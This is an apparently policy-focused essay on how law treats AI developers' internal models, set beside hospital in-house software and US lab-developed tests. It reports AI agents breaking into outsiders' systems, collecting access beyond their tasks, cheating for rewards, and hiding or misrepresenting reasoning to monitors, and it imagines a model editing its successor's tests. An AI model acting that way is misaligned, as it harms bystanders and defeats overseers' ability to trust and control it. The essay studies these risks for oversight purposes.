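The cause resembles the scenario in Stix and colleagues' primer. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating, which may have taught them to cheat again. Many agents already had the answer to their exercise but carried on because they wrongly believed that the scoring required more. Some stopped working on their own exercises and began to collect access and information that might help the group. None of this improved their scores, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests a plan to take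 over the company. But the agents had gone well beyond their task, and staff had missed chances to stop them. One team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May, and after a security alert on 27 June, on-call staff allowed the exercise to continue.

Anthropic found less severe cases in its own records. Its September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties and stopped once it concluded that they were real. When researchers re-ran the episode, the model continued the attack in most runs, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. Mythos 5 caused more concern. Despite considerable evidence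 that it was on the real internet, it published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

After these discoveries, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious. It also simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 percent, which is an improvement but still worrying. Anthropic warns that models may behave differently in the real world than in a simulation.

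Sceptical experts interviewed for Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed the incidents on preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built. The companies had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards, and the models were trying to complete security exercises, which call for hacking. This explanation fits Anthropic's cases fairly well. The company believes proper isolation would have prevented them, and it found no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. The explanation fits OpenAI's case less well, because some of the agents had abandoned their exercises.

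Tests outside the companies also found problems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Blaming human error is not reassuring if the errors keep happening. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that staff at both companies at first failed to notice the breakouts. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the newspaper that the companies were moving too fast to do things well.

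All of these were tests, and outsiders know less about what goes wrong when models do a company's real work. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discloses one instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. That same month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The extension partly answers the complaint in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that developers mostly did not monitor their own use, but it also means that much of Anthropic's internal use had previously lacked such monitoring.

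Monitoring also has weaknesses. One common method is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Maheshwari and colleagues count at least two occasions on which Anthropic accidentally exposed that reasoning to training, which could teach a model to write reasoning that satisfies its monitors. Anthropic is unsure how much this affected Mythos Preview. The blogger also doubts that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model, because it ran about 141,000 exercises with unintended internet access and discovered this only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Axios reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents.

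### AI research that outpaces preparation

An internal model could also cause harm by doing exactly what its developer wants. To illustrate this, Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, meaning that each year's methods need a third of the computing power of the previous year's to train a system to the same level of performance. They then suppose that a company uses an advanced model in its research and that efficiency improves ninefold a year instead.

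Efficiency triples each year at the old pace and grows ninefold each year at the new one. A ninefold gain is two successive triplings, so the company now needs only six months to make what was a year's gain.

This doubles the speed of research, since a year's gain takes six months, although the primer calls it tripling the rate of progress. At three times the speed, a year's gain would take four months and efficiency would improve 27-fold a year. The calculation also holds the new pace constant. If each new model sped up research further, six months would shrink to three and then to weeks, but the pace would level off if computing power or human judgement ran short.

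Even if the pace of AI progress doubled and then held steady, the developer would have half as long to test each model before using it to build the next. Outsiders would be worse off, since they judge progress mainly by released models. If the developer released nothing for a year and then launched its best system, the public would face what used to be two years' progress at once.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

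Models are also taking on work beyond coding. Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports the company's September estimate that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude still led this work under human supervision. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions, when someone has to choose what to try next. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026.

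The unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, according to thezvi. On a general index of capabilities, it was ahead by only about a month's normal progress. An outsider who knew only the general index would therefore underestimate how useful the model was for building its successor.

A model can do much of the work on a project without making the whole project much faster. If coding takes half the time and a model makes it ten times faster, the project goes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Human review of code is one bottleneck at Anthropic. Such bottlenecks make a sudden explosion in AI progress less likely while people still check the work, but they also give companies a reason to check less.

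Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, and the 26 percent estimate relies on ratings by its own models. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, criticised the company's earlier risk report, from February, for how it used staff surveys to show that AI could not yet automate research. The report had counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR recommended a larger sample and better questions. METR also objected that research could speed up substantially well before AI fully automated it. The errors it found would have led Anthropic to underestimate the risk, which makes it harder to dismiss the company's concern as advertising.

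The best evidence for the sceptics comes from a competitor, Google DeepMind. In October 2026 the company reported that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

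In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been describing changes since the October report, or using the term loosely for any help from AI. An executive also has reason to make his company's progress sound exciting. The measured figures deserve more weight than the interview, but they are a month older, and AI was changing fast enough that year for a month to matter.

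AI is clearly doing a large share of research at the leading developers, and at Anthropic it has sped that research up. A runaway loop, in which each model builds a better one with little human help, is still a forecast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that this loop is not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. People at OpenAI are also worried. According to Mills, the company's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development.

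### Power gathered unseen by a few people

Stix and colleagues also imagine that only a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model. The group may begin with ordinary company business and drift into personal aims, or have those aims from the start. The model can write persuasive messages, find people's psychological weaknesses and help plan complicated schemes. In the extreme case, the group uses it to undermine or overthrow an elected government.

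A conspiracy usually needs many helpers, any of whom may refuse, talk to a journalist or leave written evidence. If AI systems do the helpers' work, fewer secrets leak and the conspirators need fewer people to agree. Governments might also get no warning. They can watch for new data centres and large chip purchases, but a company that improved its AI mostly through better software would need neither.

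A company could also gain power without a plot if a government came to depend on its models for military or intelligence work and could no longer easily refuse what the company wanted. Some internal systems already directly affect members of the public, who never operate them. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's statement that Grok would read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to decide what to show people.

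No coup of this kind has happened, and there are reasons to doubt that one could stay secret. Running thousands of copies of a model takes a lot of computing power, which somebody has to schedule and pay for. Mills's anonymous sources show that secrets do get out of Anthropic and OpenAI. But this protection depends on how many people the company needs, and automation is meant to reduce that number.

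### Who bears the risk

The intensive-care module and the research model are both unreviewed tools used only by the organizations that made them, but the people they might hurt are in very different positions.

| | Intensive-care module | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces the risk? | Patients in the unit | Other companies, users of later models and possibly the wider public |
| Do they know? | They know they are in hospital, though perhaps not that software ranks them | Usually only if the developer tells them |
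| Do they gain from the tool? | Yes, if it works | Indirectly, if at all |
| How many could it hurt at once? | Up to 40 in a 40-bed unit | No clear limit |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | The hospital can switch off the module, but a death is final | The developer can repair systems, but it cannot recall a copied model |

The module may harm a patient in the unit, but it may also benefit them. A doctor can weigh that risk against the benefit for the same patient, and a study like Kaiser's can show whether patients benefit overall. Hugging Face, by contrast, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's exercises and gained nothing from them. It disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models.

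The public benefits from internal models, which can find security flaws before criminals do and speed up research that may lead to better medicines. But each person's share of these benefits is small and arrives later, while the company gains its advantage over competitors immediately. The company also decides how much risk other people should bear for that advantage, whereas a hospital rarely makes such a decision about people who are not its patients.

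Medical errors can sometimes harm outsiders, as when a faulty test for an infectious disease misleads a whole town. But a mistake in one 40-bed unit could not, at any one moment, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which is California's threshold for a catastrophe. A research model could reach that threshold through a single cyberattack, or through a fault passed on to a successor with millions of users. Nobody has documented an injury of that kind from internal use. The harm seen so far has been stolen data, compromised computers and the cost of cleaning them up.

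The harm to Hugging Face was also mostly reversible, because the company could rebuild its servers. The hospital's mistakes can be worse in that respect, since a patient could die because the module rated her as low risk. Harm from an AI company's internal model can also be hard to reverse if the model escapes or a thief copies it, because nobody can then be sure of finding every copy.

*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* contrasts a car maker, which can drive a prototype around its own campus without endangering pedestrians outside, with a laboratory whose pathogens might leak. A commenter on the article thought a test aircraft was a better comparison than the laboratory, because it eventually has to fly and can then damage its surroundings. The incidents of 2026 look more like the aircraft, since they did real but limited damage to bystanders. An escaped or stolen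 model would be closer to the pathogen. The intensive-care module is like the prototype car in that it doesn't endanger people outside, but it can harm the patients inside the hospital.

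## How exemptions grow and how they shape makers' choices

Makers can choose which side of a legal boundary to work on. If the law asks less of a tool that never leaves its maker, a hospital or company has a reason to keep the tool inside, and perhaps to look for ways of serving more people without letting it out. One worry about such exemptions is that they attract activity and then become hard to remove. It rests on four premises:

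1. The law asks much less of a tool that its maker uses inside than of the same tool supplied to others.
2. Makers therefore keep some tools inside that they would otherwise have sold or released.
3. The definition of "inside" does not limit how large the activity can grow.
4. Once many people depend on the activity, lawmakers struggle to withdraw the exemption.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a tool may spread simply because patients need it, in which case it might have spread under stricter rules too. American laboratory-developed tests provide the longest record for testing the argument, because the FDA mostly left them alone for almost fifty years.

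### From hospital laboratories to national businesses

Congress gave the FDA its modern powers over medical devices in 1976. At the time, laboratories mostly made simple tests for patients at their own or nearby hospitals, and the FDA did not enforce the device rules against them. The agency later called this enforcement discretion, meaning it believed it could regulate the tests but chose not to. Unlike the current European exemption, this restraint had no basis in statute and came with almost no conditions.

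The tests stayed in the laboratory, but healthcare providers could send it specimens from anywhere, which ArentFox Schiff's *FDA’s Attempt to Regulate Lab-Developed Tests Struck Down in Federal Court* describes as the usual arrangement. From 1996, Myriad Genetics sold a test for inherited mutations that raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and brought samples from across the country to Salt Lake City for analysis. Couriers and sequencing machines made it practical for a laboratory to serve the whole United States without selling test kits.

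In October 2014 the FDA published two draft guidances that would have ended most of its restraint in regulating in-house tests. It argued that since 1976 many of these tests had become complex, and that companies with no other part in a patient's care were selling them nationwide to guide major treatment decisions. The agency planned to phase in its rules over nine years, starting with the riskiest tests. It would still have spared low-risk tests, tests for rare diseases and some tests for needs that no approved product met.

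Laboratories objected that the plan was burdensome and that an agency could not impose such duties through guidance. The FDA announced in November 2016 that it would not finalise the drafts. In a discussion paper two months later, it suggested exempting most tests already in use from premarket review.

Congress then considered the VALID Act, first introduced in 2020, which would have put laboratory-developed tests and commercial test kits under a single set of FDA rules. A Senate committee attached it to an FDA funding bill in 2022, but Congress left it out of the funding law that September and the year-end spending bill in December.

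### The 2024 rule and the court that struck it down

The FDA went ahead without Congress. Its final rule of 6 May 2024 changed the definition of diagnostic products to include those made by laboratories. Manatt's *Court Strikes Down FDA’s Final Rule on Laboratory-Developed Tests* explains that the agency planned to enforce the rule in phases over four years, with exceptions for some categories of tests.

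Two of those carve-outs are relevant to the claim that exemptions grow. The first let laboratories keep offering most existing tests without premarket review, because the FDA feared that patients would otherwise lose access to them. Although the FDA was determined to end its restraint, by 2024 it did not think it could review all the tests that had been developed under it. The second covered tests that a laboratory within a healthcare system made for an unmet need of that system's own patients. This is close to the European exemption and to the small local service that the FDA had tolerated in 1976.

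The laboratories' trade body, the American Clinical Laboratory Association (ACLA), sued anyway. In *Federal Court Vacates FDA Rule on Laboratory Developed Testing Services*, ACLA objected that the rule would have regulated "virtually all" laboratory-developed testing services as devices. The Association for Molecular Pathology brought a second case and called the rule "a historically unprecedented power grab", as quoted in Foley & Lardner's *Texas Court Vacates FDA’s Laboratory Developed Test (LDT) Final Rule*.

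On 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan, of a federal district court in Texas, agreed with them and vacated the whole rule. The statute's definition of a device lists instruments, machines, reagents and "similar or related" articles, among other things, and he took this to mean physical products. He considered a laboratory test to be a professional service that people perform with such products. The FDA may regulate a reagent or an analyser that a company sells to the laboratory, but it has no authority over the laboratory's work with them.

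The judge also relied on CLIA, the separate law on laboratories. If the FDA already had full power over laboratory tests, Congress would have had less reason to create another system under the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Manatt reports that the judge concluded this agency alone should regulate the tests.

The FDA argued that a test contains the same parts and serves the same purpose whether a laboratory or a manufacturer makes it. That is hard to dispute from the patient's side, since a false result does the same harm either way. But the court had to decide what Congress had authorised. Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025) stresses the judge's reliance on *Loper Bright*, the June 2024 Supreme Court ruling that ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable interpretation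 of an unclear law. That ruling came less than eight weeks after the FDA published its rule.

The FDA may therefore have lost because of when the case was decided. For the previous forty years, a court that found the statute unclear had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency. The FDA's odds were probably better in 2014 than in 2025, though a judge who found the text as clear as Jordan did would have ruled against the agency at any time.

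The laboratories argue that there was never an exemption to remove, because the FDA never had the power to regulate their tests. Gonzalez (2025), whose law firm represented the Association for Molecular Pathology, refers to the FDA's "purported" policy of enforcement discretion in *Federal District Court Vacates FDA’s Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*. If the laboratories are right, the American case is less an example of how exemptions become entrenched than of the danger of leaving a statute's reach untested for half a century.

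The judge ruled a few weeks before laboratories had to meet the first new requirements and sent the matter back to the FDA, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The LDT Final Rule Bites the Dust*. The government did not appeal. In September 2025 the FDA restored its regulation's old wording, which leaves the tests under CLIA. Only a new act of Congress would now give the agency clear authority over them.

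### Medical need or lighter rules?

Laboratories attribute the growth in the number of these tests to medical need. When researchers link a new gene to a disease, a laboratory can offer a test within months, even if too few patients need it to interest a manufacturer. In *District court strikes down the FDA’s final laboratory developed tests rule*, the laboratory medicine association ADLM welcomed the ruling on who may regulate the tests and emphasised their importance for diagnosis. On the laboratories' account, stricter rules would have led to fewer tests, rather than the same tests going through review.

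Some companies, such as Theranos, organised themselves around the exemption, but others sought FDA approval. Exact Sciences analyses Cologuard, a stool test for bowel cancer, in its own laboratories, so it could have tried to offer the test without approval. It applied anyway, and in 2014 the FDA approved the test on the same day that Medicare proposed to pay for it. Foundation Medicine took a similar route in 2017 with a new version of a tumour test that it had been selling as a laboratory-developed test.

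These companies evidently thought approval was worth the cost because it helped them get paid. Makers weigh the benefits of staying within an exemption or leaving it, as well as the legal requirements, so lighter rules do not always keep them within it.

The first and third premises hold up well for American laboratories. The second is true of some makers, but we can't tell how many, because the same restraint applied to every laboratory in the country and left no comparison group. Medical need probably drove most of the growth, and the exemption probably influenced its form, since laboratories brought patients' samples in for testing rather than sending tests out.

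### Europe tightens its exemption, then loosens it

The fourth premise is weaker in Europe. In 2017, EU lawmakers replaced the exclusion for in-house diagnostics, which they had created nineteen years earlier, with a conditional exemption. They could do so because they were writing a new law, whereas the FDA was reinterpreting an old one.

A January 2022 regulation deferred the new conditions for in-house diagnostics, according to the European Commission's *Medical Devices regulations* page. One of them, the requirement to show that no equivalent product is on the market, was due to apply in May 2022, but lawmakers postponed it to 2028 and then to the end of 2030. In December 2025 the Commission proposed deleting this requirement for diagnostics, so it may never apply.

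This deletion applies only to diagnostics, although summaries of the proposal disagree about whether it also covers other devices. The confusion may come from the lettering, because the two device regulations list similar conditions in Article 5(5) under different letters. The Commission would delete the equivalence requirement for diagnostics, which is point (d). It would keep the requirement for other devices, which is point (c), with the ten-year transition described earlier. The Commission's explanation confirms this by mentioning the deletion only for diagnostics.

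The table lists the main changes. The column on diagnostics is based on a side-by-side comparison by the Association for Laboratory Medicine, a British professional body.

| Condition | General devices, including software | Diagnostic tests |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer to another legal entity | Transfer to another health institution allowed for a justified health reason | The same |
| No equivalent product on the market | Kept, with up to ten years' further use | Deleted |
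| Technical documentation | Must still let the authority check safety, but need not describe the manufacturing process | Required only in the highest risk class, and only from unaccredited institutions |
| Duty to make each device as documented | Deleted | Deleted |
| Public declaration | Kept | May cite accreditation in place of meeting the safety requirements |

The new permission to transfer devices matters most for software. A hospital could give its intensive-care module to another hospital "in the duly justified interest of public health, patient safety or patient health". The hospital would write the justification itself and show it to the authority on request. If the module saves lives, almost any hospital without a similar tool could justify receiving it, and the proposal sets no limit on the number of recipients. Manufacture on an industrial scale would still end the exemption,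 but that limit is hard to apply to software.

Both hospitals would have to keep the module traceable, and the receiving hospital would have to report any incident to the one that supplied it. The amendment does not add a duty to tell the authority. It would drop a sentence in the current law that lets member states require hospitals to submit more information about their in-house devices. Authorities could still inspect hospitals and restrict particular types of device.

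Transfers could nevertheless make in-house software safer. A small hospital might get a tool that a better-equipped one has already tested, instead of building a poor one. Several hospitals running the same program could also compare its results, as American hospitals did with Epic's sepsis model, but they might not, since the proposal does not call for it.

Most organised pressure is for a wider exemption. The laboratory federation EFLM welcomes the end of the equivalence requirement for diagnostics and the greater freedom to transfer devices. BioMed Alliance also supports the changes for diagnostics. EANM (2026), the nuclear medicine association, wants to go further than the Commission by adding another derogation to Article 5(5). The Commission received 427 submissions on the reform before drafting the proposal, and one came from a consumer organisation.

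This looks like the entrenchment that the fourth premise predicts, with the people who benefit from an exemption much better organised than those it might harm. But the device industry is a powerful opponent of the hospitals, since it loses sales to in-house tests and gains from the equivalence requirement. The Commission also has its own reason to be flexible, because it found that the strict rules for commercial products had made some niche devices harder to obtain.

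The Commission's proposal would also make review less burdensome by putting some software in lower risk classes and having notified bodies examine fewer technical files for low- and medium-risk devices. A hospital with a good module might then find it worthwhile to certify and sell it. The reform would therefore widen the exemption while giving hospitals less reason to use it.

The proposal would similarly stop the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems from applying directly to medical devices. That would remove the odd difference in legal treatment between the company's module and the hospital's identical one. The Commission could instead add AI requirements to device law's general safety requirements, which in-house devices must also meet. If it does, hospitals might have more duties for the AI they build than they have now.

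On 8 December 2026 the member states adopted their negotiating position on the reform in the Council, according to a statement that day by the TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies. The association warned that fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements would leave gaps in safety. Its members earn money from such checks, but the warning may still be right. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position* also reports the ministers' agreement.

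The European Parliament's public health committee largely kept the Commission's text but made some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December instead of early 2027, as previously expected, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Parliament and the Council must then agree on a single text, so the provisions on in-house devices could still change.

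### When duties begin only at release

A law that regulates AI only at release creates the gap described in the first premise. Whether it would change a developer's decision depends on the money involved. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has finished a model and expects internal use to be worth $400 million over the next year, whether or not it also releases the model.

Releasing the model would earn the company $300 million from customers, after the direct cost of serving them. But it would also cost $150 million by taking computing power away from the company's research and $100 million by helping competitors catch up, leaving a net gain of $50 million. The table adds legal duties that cost $80 million to meet.

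| When the duties apply | Value if kept inside | Value if released | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $400 million | $450 million | Release |
| Only at release | $400 million | $370 million | Keep inside |
| To internal use and release alike | $320 million | $370 million | Release |

The developer keeps the model internal only when the extra legal cost of releasing it exceeds what release would earn. In the last row, the company pays $80 million whether or not it releases the model, so the duties no longer affect that choice, though they may still affect whether it trains such a model at all.

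The numbers in the example were chosen to make the decision about release close. If customers would bring in $5 billion, release would be worth $4.75 billion before any duties, and an $80 million compliance cost would hardly matter. The actual duties at release in California, mainly a public transparency report, probably cost much less than that. Revenue is therefore a strong reason to release a flagship model, and current law has probably not kept any such model in-house.

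The incentive is more plausible for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, whose advantage lay mainly in AI research. Such a model may be worth a lot to its developer but relatively little to customers, who can already buy something nearly as good. Extra duties at release could then lead the developer to keep it in-house, although there is no evidence that regulation played a part in Anthropic's case.

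Reviews also take time. If the law required a two-month outside review before release but not before internal use, the developer of the $5 billion model would lose roughly $830 million in income from customers, but would still release the model afterwards. The public would be protected from the model for those two months, while the developer's staff could go on using it without the same check.

### Selling the answers

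The estimate of lost revenue assumes that a developer must release a model to earn money from it. American laboratories avoided the equivalent problem by selling test results. A developer could do the same by having its own staff run the model on problems that customers send in and return the solutions.

Mills reports that one solution under discussion is for the top companies to keep the most advanced AI in-house and give outsiders access through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. Results from unreleased models have already reached people outside the companies. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from Anthropic's research model, an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems.

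Most laws would treat a model as released if customers can send it instructions directly, because the developer has made it available to them. But if employees use the model on customers' behalf, a law based on access might treat this as internal use, however many customers there are. The developer would then keep much of the revenue, give competitors less to study and avoid the duties that begin at release. In the illustrative example, this arrangement would beat both of the original choices.

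Having employees pass customers' questions to a model would not suit every product. Hundreds of millions of people cannot each wait for an employee to do this, and a programmer who works with a model all day needs direct access. But a company that wants a new drug candidate or a solution to an engineering problem may care only about the answer. Those are also the tasks for which the most capable models are likely to command the highest prices.

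### The debate over internal-only models

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are discussing internal-only models for a different reason. The employees and others who spoke to Mills in November 2026 feared that the companies could not make their newest models safe enough for the public. None of the reasons she reports concerns the burden of regulation. The discussions show that keeping models internal has become a serious option, but they are poor evidence that legal duties lead companies to do so.

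The sources said that more capable models are better at cheating to win rewards in training, sometimes by getting round safety measures. They also said that the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

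Both problems would remain if the companies stopped releasing models. A model could still deceive its monitors while writing the company's code, and staff would be relying on it with less outside scrutiny. Keeping a model internal does prevent customers from misusing it and makes it harder for competitors to copy. But some insiders think the companies should stop training new models entirely, which is the more consistent response for anyone who believes developers can't control their models.

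OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Those requirements could lengthen the time a model spends inside the company, as a legal review before release would, unless they also restrict internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". As an example, the company pointed to a recent model whose initial training it had delayed to improve security.

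These are promises about what the companies will do when their own money is at stake. Employees of several frontier developers told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. They were presumably worried about a company releasing a dangerous model too soon, but commercial pressure could equally lead a company to keep using a dangerous model for its own research, where the gains are large and no customer will complain.

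A law that applies only at release does not cover a model that a company keeps for internal use, whatever the company's motive. If developers keep back the models they consider most dangerous, such a law will regulate only the safer ones.

### Whether an AI exemption would become hard to remove

Whenever the FDA tried to regulate laboratories, doctors and patients sided with the laboratories because they would have lost tests they relied on. The developer of a purely internal AI model has few such allies, because hardly anyone else would notice right away if a regulator restricted the model.

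That could change if developers start selling answers from their unreleased models. A hospital that depends on such a model to design treatments, or a government that depends on one for defence, would have its own reasons to oppose new restrictions. American laboratories took decades to build that kind of support, but AI companies already have many customers and could do it much faster.

A regulator's power over internal use also depends on how the law is worded. The FDA lost because it tried to apply a statute about devices to something a judge regarded as a service. A developer could raise a similar objection in the EU, because the argument that the AI Act covers internal models depends on a recital and a broad meaning of "supply". The California and New York laws expressly mention internal use, so a company could not plausibly argue that legislators meant to cover only releases, though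 it could still challenge the laws on other grounds.

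## Proposals for overseeing AI developers' internal use

Even a law that plainly covers internal use achieves little if officials don't know which models to ask about. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular. A regulator normally establishes that the law applies to a company before demanding information and then checking compliance. But whether the law applies to an internal model may depend on how much computing power was used to train it, what it can do and how staff use it. The regulator has no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

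The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as introduced in 2025, would let officials demand technical material only from companies they already knew to be covered. Kwon and Casper point out that a developer could run a powerful internal model for years in breach of the bill. The government would learn of it only if an employee reported it or the company eventually released the model.

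Most questions to AI developers come after something has gone wrong. On 10 August 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led dozens of members of Congress in demanding more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their security lapses. Both companies sent some information, but neither was as transparent as the members had asked, according to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). The members knew what to ask about only because the incidents were already public.

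Device regulators face a similar difficulty when a hospital never declares its software. But they know where the hospitals are, and the Belgian inspectors found an intensive-care module by visiting eight hospitals and asking.

### Thirteen small updates

Even a regulator that knows about a model may have outdated information about it. Customers want a released model to behave consistently, but an internal model has no customers, so its developer can retrain it or connect it to new tools at any time. Existing rules require a new assessment or disclosure after a significant change, but Kwon and Casper show that these rules let the developer decide which changes are significant. The EU's Code of Practice requires reassessment when a developer has "reasonable grounds to believe" that changes have materially undermined its earlier safety justification. In California, developers describe in their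 own frameworks how they decide whether a model has changed enough to require disclosure.

Suppose the developer assesses the research model on 1 January, when it can reliably finish coding tasks that would take a skilled engineer ten hours. The company's framework treats an update as material if it increases this task length by more than 5 percent. Each week the staff train the model further on the company's own code, and the task length rises by 4 percent. None of the quarter's thirteen updates counts as material, but by the end of March the model can finish tasks of 10 × 1.04¹³ hours, or about 16.7 hours, two-thirds longer than when the company assessed it.

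The test also misses changes in what the model is allowed to do. In the third week, the model gets permission to start experiments by itself. In the sixth, it is allowed to edit the code that tests its successor, and from the ninth, its smaller changes go into the company's code without human review. Engineers might reasonably see each step as a convenience, but together the steps let a model that nobody has reassessed alter the tests for the next one.

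An easy partial fix would be to have the developer compare each version with the last one it reported, instead of with the previous week's. The 5 percent rule would then require a report every two weeks. A 25 percent rule would require one in the sixth week and another in the twelfth, which seems manageable. Permissions are harder to handle because there is no agreed scale for them.

Without such a fix, the next scheduled report is the only safeguard, and Kwon and Casper warn that quarterly reports may amount to "periodic snapshots of moving targets". California also asks only for summaries, so the state might read in March that the model had improved without learning by how much.

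### Duties triggered by function or computing power

Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a system does, whatever its developer calls it. A system would be covered if the organisation relies on it for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, argues for a similar scope in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), which states that safeguards must address risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

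A function-based rule resembles device law in that software becomes a medical device because of its intended purpose. The rule would cover the research model as soon as engineers relied on its code. It could also cover the fifty small models that a safety researcher trains to lie, because those have reduced safeguards by design. That would burden useful research for little benefit, so the rule would probably also need a minimum level of capability. A bigger weakness is that the regulator would depend on the developer to report what its systems do.

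Lawmakers could instead have dangerous capabilities trigger oversight. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in June, that would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if a law applies only to developers that find dangerous properties in their models, developers have a reason not to look for them. That objection is weaker against a reporting duty that already covers every frontier developer, but a company that tests less would still have less to report.

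Computing power is easier to measure. If duties began once a developer had used a set amount to run a model, the law would also cap how much the developer could use the model before meeting the security requirements. Suppose the limit were one million chip-hours. Three researchers sharing eight chips for a week would use 1,344. The research model, running day and night on 1,000 chips, would reach the limit at the end of the sixth week, about when it got permission to edit its successor's tests.

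Like the ban on making in-house devices on an industrial scale, this limit is based on quantity, which is a poor guide to danger. A harmless model that sorts the whole company's email might exceed the limit, while a small model that is very good at hacking might stay below it.

Thresholds based on training computation have more problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. They also ask what should happen if a covered model discovers a better design and the developer uses that design to train a new model with too little computation to be covered. Research models are built to make such discoveries, so a threshold might cover a research model but miss its successor, and this becomes more likely the better the research model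 works.

### Registration of developers and models

From January 2027, New York will require large developers to register with the state. Registration will partly solve the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because officials will know which companies to question, though not which internal models those companies have. Identifying the companies is the easier part, since Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025 that only five to ten American firms were working at the frontier.

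A register of models would be closer to the hospital's public declaration, which names every in-house device. Charnock and colleagues considered asking developers how many internal deployments they had at any one time and how long each had been running, but gave this a lower priority than questions about what the models do, how independently they work and how the company monitors them. That order makes sense for someone reading a report about a known model, but a regulator that doesn't know what exists needs a list of models first.

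Charnock and colleagues expect compiling the first inventory to account for much of the initial cost of reporting. A public register could also reveal to competitors, months before a new model's release, that a developer had finished training it. A confidential register would avoid that, but it would keep journalists and researchers from asking about the models on it.

New York's rule would identify the developer in the running example but not the research model. A register of models would reveal that the research model exists, which the public did not know about Anthropic's Model 2 before August 2026. The register would not show how the company used the model, and the entry might not change during the thirteen updates.

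### Risk reports for major internal use

Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers report why it is safe each time they internally deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model. Their guide sets out three questions for the developer to work through.

1. **Does the system pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released?** It might be more capable or have fewer safeguards. Its training might also make unintended aims harder to rule out, for example because it reasons in numbers that people cannot read.
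2. **Does the previous safety case still hold?** A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It fails if the means, motive or opportunity for harm has increased since the last report. A serious unforeseen incident should also prompt a new one. The developer then has 14 days to send an update.
3. **Have three months passed since the last report?** If so, the developer sends a routine one, which may largely repeat the last if little has changed.

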